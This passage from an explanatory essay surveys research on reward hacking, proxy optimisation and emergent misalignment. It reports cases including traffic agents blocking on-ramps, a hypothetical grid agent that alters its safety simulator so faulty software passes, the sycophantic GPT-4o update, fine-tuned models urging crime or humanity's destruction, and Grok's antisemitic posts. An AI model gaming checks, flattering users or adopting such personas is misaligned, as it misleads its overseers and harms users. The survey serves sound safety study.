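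Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, infer from results like these that strong optimisation of general-purpose AI will plausibly go against its developers' intentions by default. They argue that the conditions for a good outcome are narrow and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The claim about the breaking point is well supported, because tests sample the most extreme errors least. The claim that the conditions are narrow needs an estimate of how often real errors take the harmful forms, which the theorems don't provide.

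### Pairs that can never conflict

A stronger guarantee than correlation would be that no change which raises the proxy ever lowers the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some policy has a higher value than another under the first function but a lower value under the second. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

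In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because choosing a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off.

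The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both the proxy and the owner's reward function. Always cleaning the kitchen, and also cleaning the bedroom nine days out of ten, scores 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the owner's function, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost everywhere. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two reward functions are unhackable over all policies, including random ones, then either they rank every policy the same way or one of them scores all policies alike. The reason is geometric. As in the three-state example, each policy is a point in a region and each reward function is an arrow. Unless two arrows point the same way, some small step from the middle of the region goes forward along one and backward along the other. Considering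 only policies that nearly maximise the proxy doesn't help, because that set still has a middle. The result can fail only for smaller sets, and every finite set that contains policies at different points has some unhackable pair of reward functions that rank those policies differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this exception to obtain an unhackable pair by comparing only two policies, the newly trained one and a reference policy.

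The theorem shows that nearly every proxy could go wrong in some comparison of policies, but Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value as a conflict, even though training is unlikely to find such a policy. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. The definition also doesn't distinguish a tiny loss from a disastrous one.

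### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving, because designers choose proxies that work for some ordinary behaviour they have in mind. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, which excludes a flipped version of the true reward. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on a reasonable proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

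They tested this definition in five environments. One is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is shorter journeys. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

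| Environment | What the proxy gets wrong | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with a penalty for leaving familiar situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards speed, not short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Ignores political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | Puts saving money first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
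| Language model | Uses a smaller, less reliable reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards a spot from which all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone did worse than not training. The language-model row simulates the true reward with a larger reward model.

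The penalty in the last column comes from a theorem. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each reward's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

The χ² divergence measures how much the new policy's behavior differs from the base policy's. It is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the base policy does it, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. Suppose the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward is 0.9, and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.43 standard deviations. If χ² is 10, the bound is −0.42, so the true reward may have fallen. If the new policy does anything the base policy never does, the theorem gives no lower bound.

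The penalty applies to the situations the agent reaches, not just to its choices in each one, because small changes in those choices can lead to very different situations. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time chooses almost the same doses as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalties on choices alone failed to improve on the base policy there and in the pandemic simulation. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge as language models take on longer tasks.

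### Errors that help

These results all compare the proxy with the goal but leave out the training method. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient, the usual way of training language models on rewards, and found that a wrong reward can be harmful, harmless or helpful.

Policy gradient makes an output more likely if its reward is above the current average, and the push is proportional to both the gap and the output's current probability. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the push towards the best answer is 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, and the push towards the mediocre one is 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284. Training therefore settles on the mediocre answer first and can take a very long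 time to leave it. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer gets a positive push. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long training time if the best answer starts out rare enough.

The same mechanism makes it harmful to give a bad but common answer a mediocre reward, even if the reward is too low for the agent ever to prefer that answer. Reward errors on outputs that the model almost never writes are harmless because they barely affect training, but this holds only for a limited amount of training from a given starting model and doesn't extend to best-of-N selection.

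The proofs use a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, but experiments with real language models gave their results some support. Shang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was initially much easier than the other, giving half the reward for satisfying either one could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only complete success could then teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

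The standard test of reward models counts how often the model ranks a better answer above a worse one. They also adjusted this test to ignore mistakes unlikely to affect training. The adjusted score usually predicted a language model's improvement better than the standard score did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a product with hundreds of millions of users. A proxy correlated with the intended goal had made the updated model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

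OpenAI explained what had happened in a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

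The update kept the original reward and changed the balance between signals instead of replacing one with another. OpenAI published neither the weights nor the distribution of errors, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the ratings had heavy tails or whether their errors depended on the quality of the reply. It seems likely that the errors did depend on quality, since a reply that tells someone they are right can earn approval for the same reason it is bad advice.

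*Goodhart Taxonomy* also helps to explain a gap in OpenAI's checks. The post recommends optimising one proxy and judging the result by another whose errors are independent. The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a trial release seemed to like it. But users' liking was close to what the new signal had rewarded, so the trial shared that signal's errors. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

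## Small changes to a trained model's data, weights or instructions

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. GPT-4o, for example, flattered people without any line of code instructing it to. Nobody can simply read a goal off the weights, but engineers can still make small changes to a model by editing its training examples, the weights themselves, or the written instructions it receives with each request.

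### Distance between weights

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total, and passes on the result through its outgoing weights. If you swap two units in the same layer, along with all their weights, the list of weights changes but the network still computes the same function. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, explains that the weights of two networks that have learned the same function may look far apart only because their units are in a different order.

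Rescaling causes a similar problem. Many networks use units that pass on positive totals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose such a unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Changing these to 100 and 0.01 moves the weights a distance of about 99 but doesn't affect the output. Then changing the outgoing weight from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the weights only 0.02 but reverses the sign of everything the unit contributes. *Perspective* (2017) describes another case, in networks with tanh units. Reversing the sign of every weight leading into such a unit reverses its output, so reversing its outgoing weights as well restores the original behaviour.

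*A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) concludes that the distance between two networks' weights is not meaningful by itself. It proposes first matching the networks' units, then reporting both the remaining distance and the number of swaps this took. Matching accounts for differences in unit order, but weight changes of the same size can still have very different effects.

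Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set one of Mistral-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model's score on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve. In five other models, they zeroed two of the largest weights and the scores hardly changed. An earlier study had found the Mistral weight by looking for spikes in the network's activity, which seem to be a better guide than size to which weights matter. Mistral had lost its ability to answer the questions rather than acquired the opposite goal, since a model trying to answer wrongly would have scored close to zero.

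### Insecure code and bad advice

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that about 20% of its answers were misaligned. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open coding model from the Qwen family. The misaligned answers ranged from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

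Models did not become broadly misaligned in either of two controls. In the first, they were fine-tuned on the same requests, answered with secure code. In the second, the answers were as insecure as before, and only the requests changed, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 other prompts, counting a response as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. Broad misalignment appeared with every set of wrong answers and with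 none of the correct sets. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on bad car advice that suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

Subtly wrong health advice led to a misalignment score of 61.5%, compared with 17.7% for insecure code. In datasets of a fixed size, broad misalignment appeared when about a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but only when about three quarters of the code examples were insecure.

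Wang and colleagues also produced the effect without giving the model bad answers to copy. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became misaligned on other subjects too. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

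The misalignment was also easy to undo. After about 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code model's score fell from 17.7% to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Some of this ease may be an artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length was the main reason a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

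*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions, and may not distinguish a loss of ability from a change in behaviour. Two models with similar rates can also misbehave in different ways. In the OpenAI experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

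### Why the change spreads

The fine-tuning examples only require the model to write insecure code, so it isn't obvious why anything else should change. An invented example shows one way it could happen. Suppose a model's answers come from one of three characters:

- a helpful assistant, with a starting probability of 99.9%, who writes insecure code 1% of the time;
- a malicious character, with a starting probability of 0.1%, who always writes insecure code;
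- an assistant who is helpful except when writing code, with a starting probability of one in a million, who also always writes insecure code.

If we update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, the malicious character reaches 9% after one example of insecure code, 91% after two and 99.8% after three. The third character fits the examples just as well, but it started out a thousand times less likely than the malicious one, and more insecure code can't change that ratio. The security class result is also consistent with this, because a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a class, so those examples give no reason to doubt that the assistant is helpful.

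Training doesn't literally follow these rules, and real models misbehave in only some of their answers. But OpenAI recommends thinking in a similar way, by asking what sort of person would do well at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues built smaller and cleaner versions of the effect in 2025, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They found that a very small adapter was enough, which is a trainable correction added to the model's original weights while those weights stay fixed. In a rank-1 adapter, the correction to each table of weights is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

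In later work, Soligo and colleagues argued that the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one because it fits the training examples better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrower solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training. None of their strong runs fitted the examples equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

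Drake and Eberstadt found an exception. They fine-tuned a general-purpose Qwen model with 32 billion weights on the insecure code, using adapters of different sizes, and also trained all the weights.

| What they trained | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% |
| All the weights | 0.3% |

The smallest adapter, which had rank 1, caused the most misalignment. Training all the weights changed the model's internal activity 1.75 times as much, yet almost none of that model's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn writing insecure code as a separate skill, so training draws on a bad character the model has already learned, and that with more capacity, training can build the separate skill.

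Training more parameters doesn't always prevent misalignment, though. After all the weights were trained on bad medical advice, 22% of the answers were misaligned. The pattern in the table also did not appear in smaller Qwen models, which gave misaligned answers about 2% of the time or less with every adapter. All these results come from one family of models.

### Directions for character traits

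While a model processes text, its units produce numbers called activations. Researchers can treat the activations in one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Steering means adding the same list of numbers to those activations each time, which moves the point in a fixed direction.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and steered with each. The feature with the strongest effect is normally active in passages that quote morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers. Steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment, almost completely for the insecure-code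 model but less for one trained on bad legal information.

The same year, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a simpler method to find directions for traits such as sycophancy. They averaged the model's activations over responses that showed the trait, then subtracted the average over responses that didn't. The resulting persona vector can strengthen or weaken the trait, depending on whether it is added to the model's activations or subtracted from them.

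The direction in which a feature is pushed matters, but reversing it doesn't always reverse the result. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features whose activity had fallen during the fine-tuning that made models misaligned. Restoring some of these features made the misaligned models behave well again. Yet many of the features that worked best for this had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when pushed the other way.

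The effect of steering also depends on when it happens. Chen and colleagues helped prevent a bad trait by steering models towards it during fine-tuning, which reduced the pressure to move the weights in that direction. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, while steering in random directions caused no increase.

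When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from a misaligned model, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%, so one direction does not seem to account for the whole effect. They also copied a direction from one model into another that shared only its original training, which made 2.8% of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Soligo and colleagues had found similar directions in models that they fine-tuned separately, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether the same parts of the network are responsible.

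### Wrong rewards that worked

Shao and colleagues showed that wrong rewards can still make a model better at mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in the subject, with five different rewards and measured the change in its score on MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned the reward | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
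| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers raised the test score almost as much as rewarding right ones. Rewarding wrong answers or rewarding by coin flip mostly failed on other families of models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, though rewarding right answers helped them.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to the Qwen model's tendency to write computer code in its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share to about 90% or more, whichever reward they used. But this shift can't explain the whole gain. If both accuracy figures had stayed the same, writing code in every answer would have raised the overall score by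 only 11.5 points, about half the gain from coin-flip rewards.

A coin flip favours no particular answer, so the change in the model's behaviour must have another cause. The later conference version by Shao and colleagues points to a limit in the training method on how far one update can change the probability of each word. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a word at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. The limit therefore holds back rare words more than common ones, which strengthens whatever the model already tends to write.

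Others doubt this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites work that found that the bias was too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improved. Another possible explanation is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested a true inversion of the reward, giving 0 for every correct answer and 1 for every incorrect one. According to the review, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean test. Shao and colleagues had similar results on a competition held after the models' training data ended, where the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

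The effect of a reward also depends on how far the model has been trained. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random and correct rewards to versions of a model from different points in its original training. Early versions barely improved with any reward, and later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy once the model was in mid-training, the stage after pretraining.

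What the Qwen model had already learned seems to have mattered more than what it was rewarded for, unlike in the GPT-2 accident. Memorised test answers may have made the wrong rewards look better than they were, but they can't have made the rewards informative.

### Grok's instructions

Engineers can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself MechaHitler. xAI said that an update had accidentally restored some old instructions for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. xAI also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

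xAI tested parts of the instructions and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduced on a blog. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third asked for engaging, human-sounding replies that didn't repeat the post.

None of these lines mentions hatred of anyone or reverses an earlier line. The second line would be harmless in a friendly conversation, but xAI said that in a hateful one it led Grok to put matching the earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly or refusing. The company also said that the instructions made Grok ignore its core values in some cases to be engaging. This resembles the GPT-4o update, where pleasing the user also took priority over other aims. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the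 company responsible and leaves out how much each line contributed.

### An opposite goal or a different character

Most of the evidence on emergent misalignment fits a change of character better than a sign inversion, even though a helpful assistant that starts recommending crimes can look like the latter. A model that minimised helpfulness would presumably give bad answers to every kind of question. The insecure-code models still answered most questions acceptably, and were much less likely to get facts wrong than the models trained on bad advice. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Both results fit the character of a stock villain, who has no particular reason to get facts wrong.

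The reasoning models' output sometimes described the change. After o3-mini was trained on wrong answers, its output occasionally described it as having a "bad boy persona", where the original version's output would mention being ChatGPT.

Losing safety training doesn't explain the effect either. Wang and colleagues saw just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning on secure code moved their models back towards their state before safety training about as much as fine-tuning on insecure code did. Only the adapters trained on insecure code also moved the model towards the misaligned persona.

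A character could be responsible in two ways. *Persona corruption and role miscasting* distinguishes fine-tuning that makes every role the model plays behave worse from fine-tuning that makes it play a bad role in more situations. The second kind would leave the good character intact, which might help explain why 120 examples can bring it back.

Characters and inversions can overlap, because some characters are defined by opposition. One of the ten features that best controlled misalignment in GPT-4o responds to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense, and some of the reasoning models mentioned a persona called "AntiGPT". A model that has read enough satire has in effect learned a rough form of inversion, but as a style of writing that is far less precise than the exact negation −V.

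For these models, the size of an edit matters less than which existing characters or habits it brings out. Changes in those characters or habits may be easier to measure than distance between weights. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, though their tests of the model's behaviour still showed no misalignment at that level.

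## How optimisation strength sets the damage, and whether human values are fragile

How much harm an error in an objective does depends on how far the agent can push the world towards high scores. Many of the results above assume that the agent finds the outcome its objective scores highest. A weaker agent may never reach the outcomes where its objective is wrong.

Cross and colleagues represent optimisation strength by a number k that starts at zero. Their main example is the Boltzmann optimiser. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x before the agent does anything, and let g(x) be the agent's score for it. An agent of strength k changes the probability to

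p(x)e^(kg(x)) / Σ p(y)e^(kg(y)).

The sum runs over all outcomes y and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and as k grows, probability moves towards the outcomes with the highest scores. If one outcome scores 0.1 more than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e^(0.1k), which is 2.7 at k = 10 and 22,000 at k = 100.

At the railway junction with two switches, the agent's scores match people's for the three safe settings (0.9, 0.7 and 0.4), but it scores the crash setting 1.0, while people score it 0. Suppose that before the agent takes over, the switches are in the crash setting one time in 1,000, and the three safe settings are equally common.

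| Strength k | Chance of a crash | Agent's average score | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 17 | 1.6% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 5.7% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The objective is the same in every row. Up to a strength of about 17, the faulty agent runs the junction increasingly well because it learns to prefer the straight route to the slower ones. Beyond that, it can gain little more except by crashing the trains. Its own score rises throughout, so anyone watching only that score would see steady progress.

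With these numbers, a crash becomes as likely as the straight route at an optimisation strength of about 58. Making crashes a thousand times rarer at the start, at one in a million, would raise that threshold only to about 127.

The starting probabilities also determine whether there is a harmless stage. If all four settings are equally likely at first, the true value falls immediately, from 0.50 to 0.49 at k = 1 and 0.26 at k = 10. For a Boltzmann optimiser, the true value's initial rate of change equals the covariance between the agent's scores and people's, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. The covariance is 0.04 when crashes start out rare and −0.01 when they don't. So a proxy that correlates with the true objective under ordinary behaviour, as Laidlaw and colleagues require, does some good at first, but the correlation doesn't guarantee anything about larger k.

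Other kinds of agent may skip the harmless stage. The definition Cross and colleagues use also allows an optimiser that goes straight to its top-scoring outcome as soon as k is above zero.

### Curves from language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a rise and fall of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true objective. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one.

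"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-N, the gain in true score followed the formula d(a − bd), where a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true score peaks when the proxy picks from about 150 replies and falls back to its starting level at about 24 million. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls. With larger proxy reward models, the true score rose further before falling.

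When training uses the usual penalty for straying from the original model, with strength β, the best possible trained model is exactly a Boltzmann optimiser with k = 1/β, so a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation. But in the 2022 experiments, adding the penalty didn't noticeably improve the true score at a given distance from the original model. It had much the same effect as stopping training early.

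In 2023 Coste and colleagues found that combining several reward models, and giving lower scores to replies on which the models disagreed, reduced the fall. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The exact curves come from the models of the time, and there is no reason to expect the same values of a and b in newer ones.

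### Stopping before the fall

To stop training in time, engineers need to know when the true objective might start to fall, even though they can't measure it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for when to stop. It uses the geometric picture from the three-state example, where each policy is a point in a region with flat sides and each reward function is an arrow. Suppose the angle between the true arrow and the proxy's arrow is at most θ, and training always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

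In the middle of the region, the policy moves along the proxy's arrow, so the true value also rises as long as θ, the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true arrow, is below 90°. When the policy reaches a wall, it has to slide along the wall. If its new path is at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow, the path could be at an angle of up to θ + φ to the true arrow, and the true value can fall once θ + φ exceeds 90°. The rule is therefore to stop when φ exceeds 90° − θ.

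In one example, the policy moves within a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1). The true objective is height, and the proxy's arrow leans 10 degrees to the right of vertical. From a starting point of (2, 0.2), the policy climbs until it meets the sloping side at a height of 0.79. If training continued, the policy would slide down that side to (10, 0), where the height is zero. The downward path is at about 86 degrees to the proxy's arrow, above the limit of 80, so the rule stops training at 0.79.

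The rule can also be too cautious. If the arrow leans by only 5 degrees, further training would move the policy up the side to the top corner, at height 1. But the rule again stops training at 0.79, because that path is at about 89 degrees to the proxy's arrow, over the new limit of 85. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments and found that it prevented the fall but often gave up some reward. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, which is hard to justify when nobody can write down the true objective.

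Another option is to build agents that don't maximise. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a careful person might take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the best.

This limits the harm, because no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the average harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent drew from the base distribution. The designers don't need to know the measure for this to hold.

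At the junction where the chance of a crash starts at one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 1/10 crashes the trains 1% of the time and otherwise picks the straight route. Its true value is 0.89, slightly higher than the Boltzmann optimiser's at any strength. With q = 1/100 the chance of a crash is 10%, and with q = 1/1,000 a crash is certain.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. It also applies to each choice separately, so a 1% risk of a crash in each of 100 independent choices gives a 63% chance of at least one crash. A quantilizer is also unlikely to choose actions that the base distribution almost never produces. If a careful person would find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 would choose it at most once in a million.

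### How much information a safe objective needs

None of these limits would be necessary if people could specify an objective well enough for an agent of any strength. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who built the three-state example, estimate how much information that would take. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

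In one example, an electricity company has an agent maintain the software that runs its grid, and rewards the agent for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent agent would do little harm, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

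Their theorem compares two agents that are ignorant in different ways. The first picks its actions knowing nothing about the world or what people want. It is usually useless but harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. They call the best average result of such a policy the contemporary value, V₀. The second agent is very capable and understands the world but maximises an arbitrary objective. It is much more dangerous because it may rearrange everything to suit that objective. The best average true reward it can earn is the primordial value, V̄, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ and V₀.

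To stay above the threshold on average, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true objective:

(1/α) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. It is large when safe outcomes are rare, and it typically grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Attainability, α, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might be in. The formula uses the value of α for the most attainable outcome.

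Attainability matters because people write the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and only one group will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. For this to be safe, the proxy must give a safe outcome the highest score in most of the groups, and getting each group right takes information.

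Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and α is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That is a lot to write by hand, but much less than the text developers use to train a language model.

Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind. An outcome for the coding agent is a record of everything it will observe, which might take terabytes to specify. They think a safe objective may need millions or billions of these. But D measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be much less than is needed to write one down. With V† at 0.5, D would reach a terabyte only if V̄ + σ̄/2 were about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). That could be true of raw data, since random data are almost always noise, but a short rule can exclude noise.

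The theorem doesn't allow for short rules, because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is good gives no information about any other future, even one that differs by a single pixel. The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what is possible.

Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption in a second theorem. Outcomes belong to known groups, all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but α is now the attainability of a whole group. They argue that α will still be tiny if similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same circumstances. That seems right for narrow groups. But if one group contained every future in which the power stays on and nobody gets hurt, a capable agent could reach some member of it in almost any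 world. α would then be close to 1, and the bound would shrink to a few bits, however large D is. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic generalisation to later work.

Their other main result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents of limited strength. However few bits of information people provide, there is some proxy containing no more than that many bits which, when optimised at some strength above zero, gives a better average result than V₀. The agent in this theorem is a Boltzmann optimiser that starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing. The only condition is that some of those policies may turn out better than others. This matches the junction in the table, where the faulty proxy helps at low strength because its scores start out positively correlated with people's. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength, and the gain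 may be very small.

The information bound applies only to objectives that people fix in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent keep learning what people want as it works, by getting feedback and asking about outcomes it is unsure of, so people have less to specify at the start.

### The dispute over human values

If rewards were independent across outcomes, human values would be fragile almost by definition, because any future that people had not specifically approved would be a gamble. A central question in the dispute about Yudkowsky's claim is whether a learner can generalise from examples of what people value.

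Yudkowsky's best-known examples remove a whole value, such as boredom, but he has also made a broader claim about small changes, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky says that if someone starts to mutate an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value created by an AI that follows the mutated version "falls off rapidly".

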